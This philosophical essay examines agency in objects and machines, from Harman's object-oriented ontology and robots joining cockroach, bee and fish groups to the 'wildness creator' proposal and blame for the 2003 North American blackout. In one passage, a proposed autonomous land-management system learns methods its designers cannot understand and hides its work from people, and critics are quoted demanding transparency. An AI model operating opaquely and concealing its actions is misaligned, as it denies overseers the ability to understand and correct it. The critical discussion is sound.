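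If nothing ever reaches anything else, it is hard to see how cotton burns, as Harman, in *Time, Space, Essence, and Eidos*, acknowledges. Some medieval Islamic theologians and the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had held that created things never affect one another and that God does all the causing. Harman wants a version of this doctrine without God. His example is someone looking at a pine tree:

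1. There are two kinds of object. The real tree gives off oxygen whether or not you look at it. The tree as you see it exists only while you pay attention, and Harman calls it a *sensual object*.
2. Two real objects never touch, but a real object can touch a sensual one. You do this when the tree you see absorbs you.
3. This contact takes place inside a third object, which is the relation between you and the real tree.
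4. Sometimes the qualities of a sensual object come loose from it and hint at the real object behind it. Harman calls this *allure*. It can lead to an indirect connection between real objects, and that connection is a new object in its own right.

Harman's second step, the claim that objects of unlike kinds can touch directly, is meant to stop an infinite regress. Latour had described how the physicist Frédéric Joliot linked neutrons to French politics. But if neutrons and politics need Joliot to connect them, then Joliot and the neutrons seem to need another go-between, and so on.

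This is the least convincing part of his theory. A fire that doesn't respond to the cotton's smell has still touched the cotton, just as you touch a table when you touch one corner of it, so the contact is partial rather than indirect. Harman could answer that an object is a unit, so that reaching some of its features isn't reaching *it*, but this only uses the word "reach" in a more demanding sense. Allure is also hard to apply outside human life. Harman explains it through metaphor, as when a poet calls a heart a furnace, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a burning boll of cotton. Cogburn and Young (2024) find a tension between two accounts Harman has given of indirect causation, and they propose to revise his theory of metaphor.

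### What a marble is directed at

Because every real object deals only with sensual ones, Harman concludes that intentionality belongs to objects in general. He imagines some glass marbles on a table. Something is holding them up, so they must be in contact with something. Each marble must be dealing with a sensual table, because the real table withdraws from it and qualities such as hardness or flatness always come attached to objects. If you warm the table or spill something sticky on it, the marble still has the same table under it, much as you still see the same tree when the light changes.

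The argument depends entirely on withdrawal, so someone who thinks that marbles touch tables has no reason to accept it. Molnar also found something like intentionality in physical things. On his view, the solubility of sugar is directed at dissolving, even if the sugar stays dry forever. But neither a marble nor sugar can be mistaken about anything, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet may have taken it for food. If COTSbot was mistaken about the stickers in the laboratory, it had a kind of intentionality that marbles lack.

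Harman's views on minds have shifted. In 2007 he set aside panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has some sort of mental life, and said he wasn't asking whether marbles think or feel. Two years later, in *Prince of Networks*, he was "warming" to panpsychism and proposed a "speculative psychology" of earthworms, armies and chalk. But he held that inanimate things don't have memory, language or plans, and that an object has a psyche only while it relates to something. He compares an object with no outward relations to a sleeper, who still exists while asleep.

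In object-oriented ontology, a machine is real whether or not anyone uses it, and perhaps has a minimal directedness that marbles also have. This doesn't imply that the machine acts, has purposes or has a mind in any sense that would interest an engineer.

### Machines, devices and hyperobjects

Levi Bryant, who gave object-oriented ontology its present name, at first opposed it. In *The Democracy of Objects* (2011), he recalls arguing with Harman by email from a relational position, a debate that convinced him he had to make room for things independent of their relations. Unlike Harman, he welcomes dispositions. For Bryant, a thing consists of powers, and we observe how those powers manifest in particular conditions. A blue mug looks different by candlelight and turns black in the dark, but it keeps the power to look blue in daylight.

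In *Onto-Cartography* (2014), Bryant went on to describe everything as a machine, meaning something that takes in flows and turns them into something else. A tree turns water, light and carbon dioxide into wood and oxygen, a reef turns light, plankton and dissolved minerals into limestone and fish, and COTSbot turns camera images and battery power into movement and injections. A machine needs no designer or purpose, and it can have other machines as parts, as an ecosystem does. Each machine is open only to some flows, so COTSbot responds to light but not to the chemicals that starfish use to find one another.

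Bryant's vocabulary suits a robot on a reef better than Harman's does, because it directs attention to what passes between the robot and the reef. It also lets Bryant say that a machine can keep its powers when cut off from its usual inputs. But a thermostat, a bacterium and a pond are all machines in this sense, so calling something a "machine" no more identifies it as an agent than calling it an "actant" does.

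Ian Bogost, a game designer and media theorist, asks what it is like to be a thing, such as a camera or a computer chip. The question recalls Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. Bogost thinks we can speculate about the answer in a disciplined way by studying how a device works and looking for metaphors that fit, though he doesn't claim that we could ever find out. Leach (2020), in *Machine Sensation*, applies this idea to machines that people treat as humanlike, including Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor and the robot tortoises that William Grey Walter built. A robot that seems to listen has microphones and a sound chip instead of ears, and Leach argues that we understand such machines better when we attend to how alien they are.

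This is a sensible corrective to treating machines as little people. For COTSbot, it would remind us that the detector processes image patches and probabilities, not a view of the whole reef. But we can also learn this by asking what information the detector receives and uses. Asking what this is *like* for the robot assumes that it is like something, which neither Bogost's method nor Harman's theory can show.

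Timothy Morton, a literary scholar who writes about ecology, uses the term *hyperobjects* for things so spread out in time and space that we only ever meet local pieces of them. Examples are global warming and the world's plutonium, one common form of which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A diver who sees bleached coral sees an effect of global warming, not global warming itself. Morton's *Here Comes Everything* makes the same point about a coin, whose far side you never see *as* the far side, however often you turn it over.

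The idea captures something true about how people experience the climate, but it is less clear that global warming is one object. It might be better to call it a trend that scientists calculate from many measurements, in which case there is no single hidden object behind the bleached coral. Even if it is an object that affects every reef on Earth, it pursues no goals, so despite its enormous power it is an agent only in the broadest sense.

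### A robot in a shed

Suppose COTSbot is sitting in a shed with its power off. Nobody is using it or thinking about it, and it will stay there until spring. The two camps describe it differently:

| | Is it an agent now? | What is it? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latour | Only if it makes some difference, such as taking up a shelf that someone needs | Whatever its present connections make it, so mostly a stored item | New connections, such as a crew, a boat and a reef |
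| Barad | The question is badly formed, because agency isn't something a robot has | Part of a larger arrangement that marks it off as "the robot" | A practice that draws the boundaries elsewhere |
| Harman | It isn't acting, but that says little about what it is | The same object that worked on the reef | Switching it on changes what it does, and only a deeper change alters what it is |
| Bryant | It isn't operating, but it keeps its powers | A machine that can turn images into injections | Gaining or losing powers, for instance if someone erases its software |

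Harman's and Bryant's views are closer to how people normally treat stored equipment. The engineers expect to find the same robot in spring, and if it had rusted through, they would say that something had happened to the robot itself. Latour can explain the rust by the damp air and trace the robot's history from the reef to the shed. But he has trouble explaining why the stored robot could inject a starfish next week and a broom couldn't, unless he allows the robot some structure or power that isn't at work now.

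The relational view is better at answering another question, namely why divers rather than robots still do the killing on the reef. To explain that, we would have to look beyond the machine to approvals, money, rival methods and the habits of the people who run the program. A sensible investigator would ask both questions and wouldn't need to accept either view.

Harman allows that some relations change what a thing is. In his history of the Dutch East India Company, he borrows the term "symbiosis" from Lynn Margulis for the few connections that permanently altered the company, which he distinguishes from the many events in which it merely took part. For COTSbot, the arrival of a single-dose poison might count as a symbiosis, since the design depended on it, but an ordinary afternoon of injections would not. RangerBot's refit to spread coral larvae is harder to classify, and although Harman's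 distinction is useful to historians, he gives no rule for applying it.

Calling the switched-off robot dormant in Harman's sense doesn't help us decide whether it is an agent, because a stone can be dormant in that sense too. List's comparison of AI systems waiting for a prompt to hibernating animals is different, since a hibernating animal is an agent that is resting. By Harman's standard the robot isn't fully dormant anyway, because it rests on the floor of the shed, as the marbles rest on the table, and so has whatever directedness marbles have. Switching it on adds searching, tracking and injecting, but nothing more of that kind of directedness. To decide whether these activities amount to action, we have to go back to reasons, needs or goals.

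An idle language model raises a problem that the robot doesn't. Its settings may be stored on one disk and copied to others, and a thousand sessions may start from one copy tomorrow. Harman can count the file, each copy and each session as objects, so he doesn't have to choose between them. But this doesn't help us work out which of them might be an agent.

### Bats and toasters

Many critics object that a theory which starts by calling everything an object erases the difference between living things and artefacts, such as that between a bat, which has a world of its own and can starve, and a toaster, which can only break. Some also object on moral grounds that if the extinction of a species and the closure of a restaurant are each the end of an object, the theory seems to give us no reason to care more about the extinction.

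Harman and his allies answer the moral worry by saying that two things can be equally objects without mattering equally, just as two things can be equally heavy without mattering equally. Bryant has insisted that a flat ontology doesn't require a flat ethics, though he admitted in 2012 that he wasn't sure what an ethics that didn't centre on humans would look like. The theory allows people to value species above restaurants but gives no reason for doing so.

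Harman says that a good theory must eventually distinguish between kinds of being, but has to "earn" its distinctions instead of assuming them at the start. He particularly distrusts the habit of putting humans on one side and everything else on the other. This is a reasonable way to begin, because there is more than one line to draw. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson pointed out that a stone you kick moves with the energy of your kick, whereas a dog you kick responds with its own energy. COTSbot belongs with the dog on this test, since a pattern of light sets it off and its battery supplies the energy, but it belongs with the stone according to the self-maintenance theory. Someone who assumed from the start that only the boundary around living things mattered would miss this.

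Harman's general account of objects applies equally to a bacterium and a robot vacuum cleaner, and he leaves the special features of each kind of thing to further inquiry. He could take the distinction between the two from Barandiaran and colleagues. A bacterium's parts keep rebuilding one another, unlike a vacuum cleaner's. This is a fact about how components relate, and Harman already accepts that objects depend on their components. Object-oriented ontology would then be compatible with this distinction but would not supply it.

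Another objection is that the idea of separate, self-contained objects suits animals better than it suits much of the living world. Fungi merge underground, and a coral colony consists of thousands of connected polyps with algae living inside their cells. Harman can reply that the polyp, the colony and the reef are all objects, one inside another. This avoids the boundary problem that troubled ecologists, since a reef can be real even if nobody can say exactly where it ends, but it gives no reason to think the reef is an agent.

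## Whether machines can participate in animal groups and ecosystems

On Harman's view, a coral polyp and the robot swimming above it are both objects, but this doesn't tell us whether the robot takes part in the life of the reef as the polyp does. Participation, or contributing to a process whose course depends on the contribution, comes in grades, and different evidence would show each one:

1. *Effect.* The process goes differently because of the machine. To find out, remove or alter the machine and see whether the outcome changes.
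2. *Exchange.* The machine responds to the others and they respond to it. If so, the outcome should change when the machine merely repeats its earlier movements, whatever the others do.
3. *Acceptance.* The others treat the machine as they treat one another. One can compare how long they stay near it, or how often they follow it, with how they behave towards their own kind.
4. *Shared aim.* The machine and the others pursue the same outcome. To test this, change the conditions so that the machine's usual behaviour no longer helps, and see whether it tries something else.

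A thing does not have to pass through these grades in order, because animals could accept something that never responds to them. Biologists have tested several grades by putting robots among insects and fish.

### Cockroaches choosing a shelter

American cockroaches rest together in dark places. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) placed groups of them in a lit arena for three-hour trials. The arena was one metre across and had two shelters, each big enough for the whole group. Some groups consisted of 16 cockroaches and others of 12 cockroaches and four robots. The robots were about twice the size of a cockroach and didn't look like one, but they wore filter paper carrying the chemicals cockroaches use to recognise each other.

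Cockroaches find shelters by wandering, and they stay longer when others are present. A cockroach alone under a fairly light shelter had a 6.6 percent chance of leaving in any second, so it stayed for about 15 seconds on average. With five others, the chance fell to 0.3 percent and the average stay rose to about five and a half minutes. A shelter that happens to have slightly more cockroaches therefore keeps them longer and fills up, without any cockroach leading the others or comparing the two shelters.

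The team gave the robots a rule of the same form:

*Chance of leaving in any second = q ÷ [1 + 610 × (n ÷ 30)²]*

Here *n* is the number of cockroaches and robots under the shelter, including the robot itself, and 30 is roughly the number of cockroaches that fit. The value of *q* depends on the shelter and sets the robot's preference. For robots that preferred light, *q* was 0.015 under the lighter shelter and 0.04 under the darker one. By this formula, such a robot, when alone, stays for an average of nearly two minutes in the lighter shelter and 42 seconds in the darker one. Company easily outweighs this preference, since the robot stays in the darker shelter for an average of about 48 minutes if all 12 cockroaches are there with it.

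When both shelters were equally dark and the robots preferred darkness, 28 of 30 mixed groups settled on one shelter, compared with 20 of 30 groups of cockroaches alone. The team then made one shelter lighter. Cockroaches alone made a clear choice in 22 of 30 trials, and only 27 percent of those choices were for the lighter shelter. With four robots that preferred light, the figure rose to 61 percent. Each condition produced only about 22 clear choices, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Halloy and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

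In the other 39 percent of trials with mixed groups, the robots ended up in the darker shelter with the cockroaches, against their own preference. The team ran no playback trials, but there is other evidence that influence ran both ways. The robots' program made their movements depend on the cockroaches, and the change in the groups' choices shows that the robots affected the cockroaches. In the team's model, cockroaches and robots split into separate shelters only if each has little influence on the other.

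### Would a scented stone pass?

The evidence for acceptance comes from separate tests. Outside the shelters, two cockroaches that met stayed in contact for 9.5 seconds on average. A cockroach stayed with a scented robot for an average of 7.5 seconds and with an unscented one for 2.5. The difference between 9.5 and 7.5 seconds isn't statistically significant, but the team recorded only 24 contacts with scented robots, and those contacts varied widely in length.

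Halloy and colleagues also tested something much like a scented stone. They put a motionless scented robot under one shelter and a motionless unscented one under the other, then released ten cockroaches. In about two-thirds of 24 trials, at least 80 percent of the cockroaches ended up under the shelter with the scented robot. If acceptance were enough for membership, there would be good reason to count the stone as a member of the group.

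Animals often accept things readily. In the hours after hatching, chicks become attached to almost any moving object, as Nautilus' *Animals Bow to Their Mechanical Overlords* explains in its account of later work by Halloy and the roboticist Francesco Mondada. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed its own young out of the nest. The parent has made a mistake, and its care doesn't make the cuckoo a reed warbler. Similarly, the scent enrolled the cockroaches, in Callon's sense, by deceiving them.

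Still, one important difference between a scented stone and the moving robots is that an experimenter decides where to put the stone. If the group gathers around it, her decision explains why they chose that shelter. Nobody decided where the moving robots would settle, since they and the cockroaches partly determined each other's positions.

The group's choice went against the robots' programmed preference 39 percent of the time, which suggests that the robots took part in the choice. One can object that the experimenters decided everything indirectly, because they wrote the robots' rule and even reversed the robots' preference by swapping two numbers. But the cockroaches didn't choose their rule either. Where a rule came from matters to whose purpose it serves, but much less to whether the robots took part in the choice.

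The robots and the cockroaches showed no sign of a shared aim. Their preferences were opposite in the second experiment, and each individual only followed its own rule for when to leave. But it isn't clear that the cockroaches share an aim with one another, since none of them needs to represent the group's final choice. A shared aim is therefore too strict a requirement for membership in a cockroach group. A reasonable standard for this undemanding kind of membership is acceptance together with exchange. The robots met both conditions, whereas the stone met only the first.

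### Bees, fish and a robot between them

Bonnet, Mills and colleagues (2019), in *Robots mediating interactions between animals for interspecies collective behaviors*, used robots to connect two species that do not normally meet. In Graz, Austria, young honeybees could gather around either of two robots that gave off heat. In Lausanne, Switzerland, zebrafish could swim in either direction around a ring-shaped tank shared with a robotic fish.

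The science journalist Jef Akst describes how each half worked. The bee robots used infrared sensors to estimate how many bees were nearby and became warmer as that number grew, which attracted more bees. The fish robot followed the direction of the majority and also influenced which way the shoal went. The two sets of robots also exchanged information about their animals and turned it into signals the other species could sense, such as heat and vibration for the bees and tail movements for the fish. After 25 minutes, according to EPFL's *Robots enable bees and fish to talk to each other*, all the fish were swimming anticlockwise and all the bees had gathered around one robot. The bees had become more restless than usual, and the fish kept closer together.

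This is good evidence of effect and exchange across 700 kilometres. EPFL, the Swiss university involved, goes further and calls the result a "shared decision", but the bees and fish agreed only according to a code the engineers chose. If the engineers had paired anticlockwise swimming with the other bee robot, the same behaviour would have counted as disagreement. The link was as arbitrary as the one between Stafford Beer's pond and the steel mill, but that did no harm here because nothing depended on the decision. The University of Graz lists among the project's goals mixed societies that pursue a common goal that human users can define.

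Two-way influence also seems to help a robot integrate into an animal group. Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, programmed a robotic zebrafish to follow the shoal's decisions at some times and go against them at others. They found that the robot integrated better this way than under more extreme rules.

A machine can also pass on information with little back-and-forth. A honeybee that has found food dances in the hive, and the direction and length of its runs indicate where other bees should fly. *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (2018) describes how live bees followed the dance when a robot called RoboBee performed it. Radar tracking showed that bees that then left the hive used the information to adjust their flight.

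RoboBee had never visited the place its dance indicated. The dance could still be about that place on an account like Millikan's, because the bees used it to find their way. The robot needed no internal state about food. It was built to perform the dance in a standard way, so it gave the bees information but took in little from them. A live forager can both dance and follow other bees' dances.

### Robots that learn how to join in

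In some newer experiments, an algorithm develops the robot's behaviour. *Hybrid Life* (2022) reviews work by Mariano and colleagues in which people chose the goal of making bees stop near the robots. A genetic algorithm then varied vibration patterns and kept the most successful ones until it produced signals that had this effect.

Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, took this further with a robotic guppy, a 3D-printed fish that a wheeled robot under the tank moves with a magnet. They trained four control programs in simulation to lead a guppy to a series of places, using a different model of guppy behaviour for each. They then ran 18 trials of 15 minutes per program with live fish.

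The programs found quite different strategies. In tests with a stationary simulated fish, one program never approached it, and another often came within half a centimetre. Three of the four led live fish to fewer places than they led simulated fish. The fourth, trained with a neural network that had learned from recordings of real guppies, led live fish to slightly more. Live fish also varied far more than simulated ones. Some followed the robot closely and others kept their distance, so acceptance can evidently be partial. It can evidently also wear off, since the number of places reached per minute fell by about 2.6 percent with each minute of a trial.

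The aim of leading the fish belongs more to the training process than to the robot in the tank, by Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation. In a further test, run for another purpose, Hocke and colleagues paired each program with simulated fish that followed a different model from the one it had trained on, and its performance dropped markedly. Training had adapted to each kind of fish, but the finished programs mostly did not. The fish did not share the aim either, because the experimenters chose where to lead them.

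Honeybee hives pose a different problem, because a robot there has to survive among thousands of insects that build. *COMB* (2026) presents an open, modular set of hive equipment meant to replace the devices that each laboratory now builds for itself. It also describes an earlier "robotic honeycomb" with heat sensors and heaters, which changed where the colony clustered. It lists propolis, a resin that bees use to seal and coat surfaces, as one obstacle for such devices. The bees and the robotic comb respond to each other's heat, but the bees treat the comb as part of the hive's structure rather than as another bee.

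A European project called RoboRoyale, which ran until October 2026, aimed to make robots something closer to members of a bee colony. Worker bees known as the court feed and groom the queen. Robohub's *Faced with dwindling bee colonies, scientists are arming queens with robots* describes a plan for six bee-sized robots to do this work and so influence how many eggs she lays. Czech Technical University (2024) announced a more modest result, in which robots with infrared cameras tracked bees over long periods without disturbing them. The study drew on more than 100 million images.

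If robots did take over the court's work, they would have a better claim to membership in the colony than scent could give them. Unlike a scented stone, they would be doing a job that the colony depends on and that its members normally do, and they would have to adjust to the queen to do it well. But the robots would have no stake in the colony's survival except through the people who wanted it to survive.

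### Taking part in an ecosystem

Acceptance hardly applies to a reef or a marsh, because although fish may recognise one another, water, mud and algae don't recognise anything. That leaves the test of whether influence runs both ways, as it does between the wolves and deer in a wood, whose numbers depend on each other. A large fleet of starfish-killing robots would partly resemble the wolves, since it would give more injections when there were more starfish, and so reduce their numbers. But the size of the fleet would depend on a budget, and the robots wouldn't starve if starfish became scarce. The fleet would therefore take part in the reef ecosystem while it was working there, though less fully than a predator does.

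Some machines already manage living things with little supervision. The Robot Report describes a commercial beehive from Beewise in which a robotic arm removes a frame, heats it enough to kill parasitic mites but not bees, and puts it back. In the company's own test, the treatment killed 99 percent of the mites. People want this hive to be productive and don't claim that it is wild.

Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017), in *Designing Autonomy*, asked whether a machine could manage a place to keep it wild. They started from the paradox that protecting wild places from people increasingly takes human work, such as reseeding and killing invasive species. They imagined handing this work to a "wildness creator", a deep-learning system with sensors and machinery spread across a site.

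Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020) describes the wildness creator as a system that would cancel human noise, block artificial light, filter out pollutants and remove litter. People would design its first version, but it would learn its own methods from the site and eventually work in ways they couldn't understand. It would also hide its work, so that visitors saw a landscape with no apparent human influence. Cantrell and colleagues reviewed eight existing semi-automated projects. According to Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell then taught, they proposed the wildness creator to start a discussion and did not advocate it as the solution.

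#### Would the place be wild?

*How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?*, a study of the Iberian lynx, distinguishes three kinds of wildness. Constitutive wildness depends on whether people made the animal or population what it is, dispositional wildness on behaviour such as fear of people, and self-willed wildness on living without human control. Conservationists founded new lynx populations by releasing animals bred in captivity, which reduced the lynxes' constitutive wildness. According to the study, their self-willed wildness has probably recovered since.

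Animals under a wildness creator might well have dispositional wildness, since they would seldom hear or see a person. The place would have less constitutive wildness, because people built the system that shaped it. Self-willed wildness is harder to judge and seems to depend on what the machine does. If it only stops light, noise and pollution at the boundary, the plants and animals inside are left to themselves, much as they would be on a remote island. But Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017), a commentary on the proposal, asks whether the machine could cull a species that became very abundant.

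A machine that culled deer would be holding them to a target, whereas wolves kill deer to eat and have no view about how many a wood should contain. So although wolves cull deer without making a wood any less wild, a defender of the machine can't assume that it would do the same. *Rewilding's social–ecological aims*, a study of what rewilders want, identifies nonhuman autonomy as a central goal, including nature's ability to look after itself. A wood in which a machine sets the number of deer falls short of that goal, even if no human chose the number.

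The target probably could not be free of human values either. A driverless car has a clear destination and rules of the road, but conservationists disagree about whether to protect rare species, keep common ones abundant or preserve a particular mix. The commentary credits Victor Galaz and A. M. Mouazen with the point that choosing among such goals is a value judgement. In the title of their reply to Cantrell and colleagues, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, they call for the opposite of a system that hides its work. Marco Fioretti, who writes Zona-M, adds that such a system would let people pollute without facing the consequences.

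The commentary's most interesting objection is that species under the machine's care could evolve ways to make it change their surroundings to suit them. For example, a plant might come to resemble whatever the machine had learned to protect. The machine would then be a participant in the ecosystem, since it and the organisms would be adapting to each other. That would undermine the idea of a neutral guardian, but it might also make the place wilder, because neither the designers nor the machine would fully control it.

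#### What such systems do now

In *Cultivated Wildness*, Zhang and Cantrell (2023) doubted that anyone yet practised this kind of wild-making. Their examples are closer to water engineering. The Florida Everglades look wild, but a public agency manages their water with monitoring stations, computer models and thousands of miles of canals with gates and pumps. People set the goals and use the models to help decide what to do.

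Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a more independent system in simulation. It controlled the outlet valves of two stormwater ponds modelled on the drainage of Norfolk, Virginia. At every step the program received the water depths, the flooding and a 24-hour forecast of rain and tides. It earned rewards for preventing floods and for keeping the ponds near a set level. The researchers did not teach it how engineers run such a system. After rain, it learned to open and close the valves repeatedly, releasing a little water at a time. This caused small floods downstream but kept their total volume below a limit.

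In other projects, machines mostly assist or observe. *Robots in the Garden* (2023) describes ELUA, a planted laboratory for studying how AI could help a landscape adapt instead of controlling it. *WildDrone*, a research and training project with field trials in Kenya, develops drones that monitor wildlife.

Zhang and Cantrell find the small floods in the Norfolk simulation promising because floods create habitats. They suggest training a program to cause small floods in parts of a city so that new ecosystems can form there. The program could work out when to open the valves, but people would still have to decide which parts of the city it may flood.

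## Distributed agency and blame: the 2003 North American blackout

If the Norfolk stormwater program ever controlled real valves and flooded the wrong street, the rain, tide, software and engineers would all have contributed, and people would disagree about which to blame. Investigators faced this problem on a much larger scale after about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states lost power on 14 August 2003. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

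### Two hours in Ohio

The blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs it almost second by second.

At 14:14 the software that warned FirstEnergy's operators of problems stalled while processing an alarm. Data kept arriving, but no new alarms appeared, and the system couldn't signal that its alarms had failed. At 14:41 the server running the software failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed everything, but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked. For about an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, an operator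 dismissed the report, which didn't match FirstEnergy's own screens.

Meanwhile, four high-voltage lines failed:

| Time | Line | Load when it failed | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of its rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of its rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% of its emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
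| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | About 120% of its rating | A protective relay |

The three lines that touched trees were all carrying less than their limit. The trees had grown too tall. A crew trimming trees nearby saw the Hanna–Juniper contact. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines.

A protective relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although the line had not touched a tree. Such a relay is designed to detect short circuits, which lower the voltage and raise the current, so it divides the voltage by the current and disconnects the line if the result is low enough. The voltage on Sammis–Star was about 91 percent of normal and the current was 120 percent of the line's rating, so the result was only about 76 percent of what it would be at full load and normal voltage. There was no short circuit, but the relay responded as if there were, much as COTSbot's detector responded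 to stickers.

After that, the failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Other relays also responded to overloads as if they were short circuits, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by deliberately cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed. That is about 2.4 percent of the demand that the blackout cut off.

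### Bennett's assemblage

In *Vibrant Matter*, the political theorist Jane Bennett (2010) uses the blackout to argue that agency is spread across people and things. She takes the term "assemblage" from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is a loose grouping of different things that together produce effects none of them produces alone. No member is in charge, though some matter more than others, and members can work against the rest. Bennett lists coal, wire, computer programs, legislation, profit motives and "fantasies of mastery" among the power grid's members. She borrows the word "actant" from Latour and, like him, counts anything that makes a difference as a source of action.

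Her main example is reactive power. In an alternating current, the voltage and current rise and fall many times a second. When they rise and fall in step, they deliver ordinary power, the kind that lights a lamp. When they are out of step, some of the power is reactive. Motors in refrigerators and air conditioners need both kinds, and the grid needs reactive power to keep its voltage up. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so power plants have to produce it near the people who use it, but producing it leaves them with less ordinary power to sell.

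Bennett argues that American law made the shortage of reactive power worse. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 let companies buy electricity in one region and sell it in another, which put more load on the lines between regions. According to the Task Force, sending 10 percent more power through a line takes 21 percent more reactive power, because the loss grows with the square of the current. Nobody who supported the law intended this, and Bennett takes such unintended results as evidence that the assemblage has its own agency.

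Bennett also gives electricity an active part. After the lines south of Lake Erie failed, the power they had carried reversed direction and flowed around the lake, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Electricity, she writes, sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". But current divides among the available paths according to physical law, and grid operators already had software that calculated the division across some 55,000 lines and transformers. Unlike a bacterium, which can fail to find food, a current can't fail to follow the path determined by physics. Bennett knows that she is describing electricity as if it were a person and thinks this helps people notice forces they would otherwise ignore, but her theory of assemblages doesn't depend on describing it this way.

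The Task Force's final report corrects some of the facts Bennett took from its first timeline, of September 2003. She writes that investigators still didn't know why the blackout stopped spreading. According to the final report, long lines at the edge of the affected region disconnected early and cut that region off from the rest of the grid. The report also found that long-distance power flows affected how the blackout spread but did not help to start it. At 15:05 only about 10 percent of the load on the lines around Cleveland and Akron was power that other companies were sending to each other. Reactive power ran short mainly because of local demand, so the trading Bennett emphasises explains much less than she thought. She also leaves out the stalled alarm software, which would have been a better example of a thing that changed what people did.

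### How far Bennett excuses people

Bennett concludes that individuals are "simply incapable of bearing *full* responsibility for their effects". She finds it hard to assign the strongest, most punitive kind of moral responsibility even to energy traders. She acknowledges that this view is convenient for some people, noting that FirstEnergy's directors were all too eager to conclude that nobody was really to blame.

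She argues that spreading agency out doesn't end the search for the sources of a harm but gives investigators more places to look, from selfish intentions and energy policy to housing and wildfires. She would like to name deregulation and corporate greed as the real culprits, but she claims only that corporations are one place where people can try to bring about reform. Individuals may still be responsible for how they respond to the assemblages they belong to, including whether they leave one that is likely to do harm. She compares this to riding a bicycle on gravel, where the rider can lean to either side but is only one of the things that determine where the bicycle goes.

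Bennett also thinks that moral outrage is sometimes indispensable, and mentions her own at the torture of prisoners in Iraq. But she worries that a politics devoted to blame makes vengeance look legitimate. She ends by asking whether we should acknowledge that agency is spread out, or keep understating the power of things "in the hopes of enhancing the accountability of specific humans". She calls this a matter of political judgement.

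In asking this, she assumes that acknowledging the role of things makes it harder to hold people to account. The official investigators described the software, relays and trees in great detail and still held organisations responsible.

### Why not blame the tree?

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's voluntary standards, published its own final report in July 2004 and named nine causes. Five were failings that left FirstEnergy's operators unaware of what was happening, such as having no means of detecting an alarm failure. Another was FirstEnergy's failure to control the trees, and the other three were failings of the regional organisations that oversaw the grid. NERC required each cause to be necessary, meaning that its absence could have broken the chain of events, and the nine together to be sufficient for the blackout.

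The tree contacts pass the test of necessity, since the three lines would have stayed in service without them. The stalled software passes too. But NERC excluded such "inanimate events" from its list of causes and wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". It held responsible the people and organisations whose job was to keep trees away from the lines. So NERC didn't select causes by necessity alone. The Task Force is more explicit about its other criterion, linking the idea of a cause to the organisations whose duty was to anticipate what could go wrong and prepare for it.

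The test also doesn't settle which human failings belong on the list of causes. NERC listed 23 further failings separately, as "other deficiencies" rather than causes. One was that FirstEnergy had no effective plan for reducing demand in an emergency. Yet NERC calculated that cutting demand by 2,000 megawatts after Star–South Canton failed could have halted the cascade in northeastern Ohio. Operators who didn't know about the emergency wouldn't have used a manual plan, but an automatic one could have operated without them. The same list includes the failure of NERC's own compliance programme to find and correct violations of its standards, although NERC wrote that the blackout would not have happened without those violations.

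The two official reports even disagree about whether FirstEnergy's handling of voltage was a main cause. The Task Force counts the company's poor understanding of its voltage problems among four main groups of causes. NERC lists its voltage practices among the other deficiencies, because a voltage collapse didn't start the sequence. Bennett could fairly say that such lists depend on where investigators choose to look, and that an organisation may be slow to examine its own role.

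The choice isn't arbitrary, though. Tree contacts had contributed to earlier blackouts, including one in the western United States in July 1996. FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year. Its notes from 2001 and 2002 listed many trees that needed cutting, though those from spring 2003 listed fewer. Its agreements with landowners gave it the right to cut the trees. It also had software that could work out what would happen if another line or power plant failed, but its staff didn't use it that afternoon. Unlike a tree, a relay or a stalled program, FirstEnergy could have foreseen this kind of failure and had both the means and the duty to prevent it.

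It is less clear how much blame FirstEnergy deserves. The Task Force's experts judged the company's tree care to be average for the industry, and NERC had no standard for how far trees must be from lines. These facts count somewhat in the company's favour, but they shift part of the blame to the industry and its overseers rather than to the trees.

Bennett follows Hannah Arendt in holding that we can identify the sources of an event only after it has happened, so she could reply that nobody could have foreseen the blackout. That is true of the exact sequence, since nobody could have predicted which three lines would fail, or when. But to foresee the risk, FirstEnergy needed to know only that tall trees cause short circuits, and that one neglected tree-cutting programme could bring down several lines on the same day.

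### Sharing causes and sharing blame

Bennett's case against full responsibility seems to depend on five steps:

1. An assemblage produced the blackout, and no member could have produced it alone.
2. Human intentions themselves depend on bodies, tools and surroundings.
3. So no individual was an independent source of the blackout.
4. Only an independent source of an effect can be fully responsible for it.
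5. So no individual was fully responsible for the blackout.

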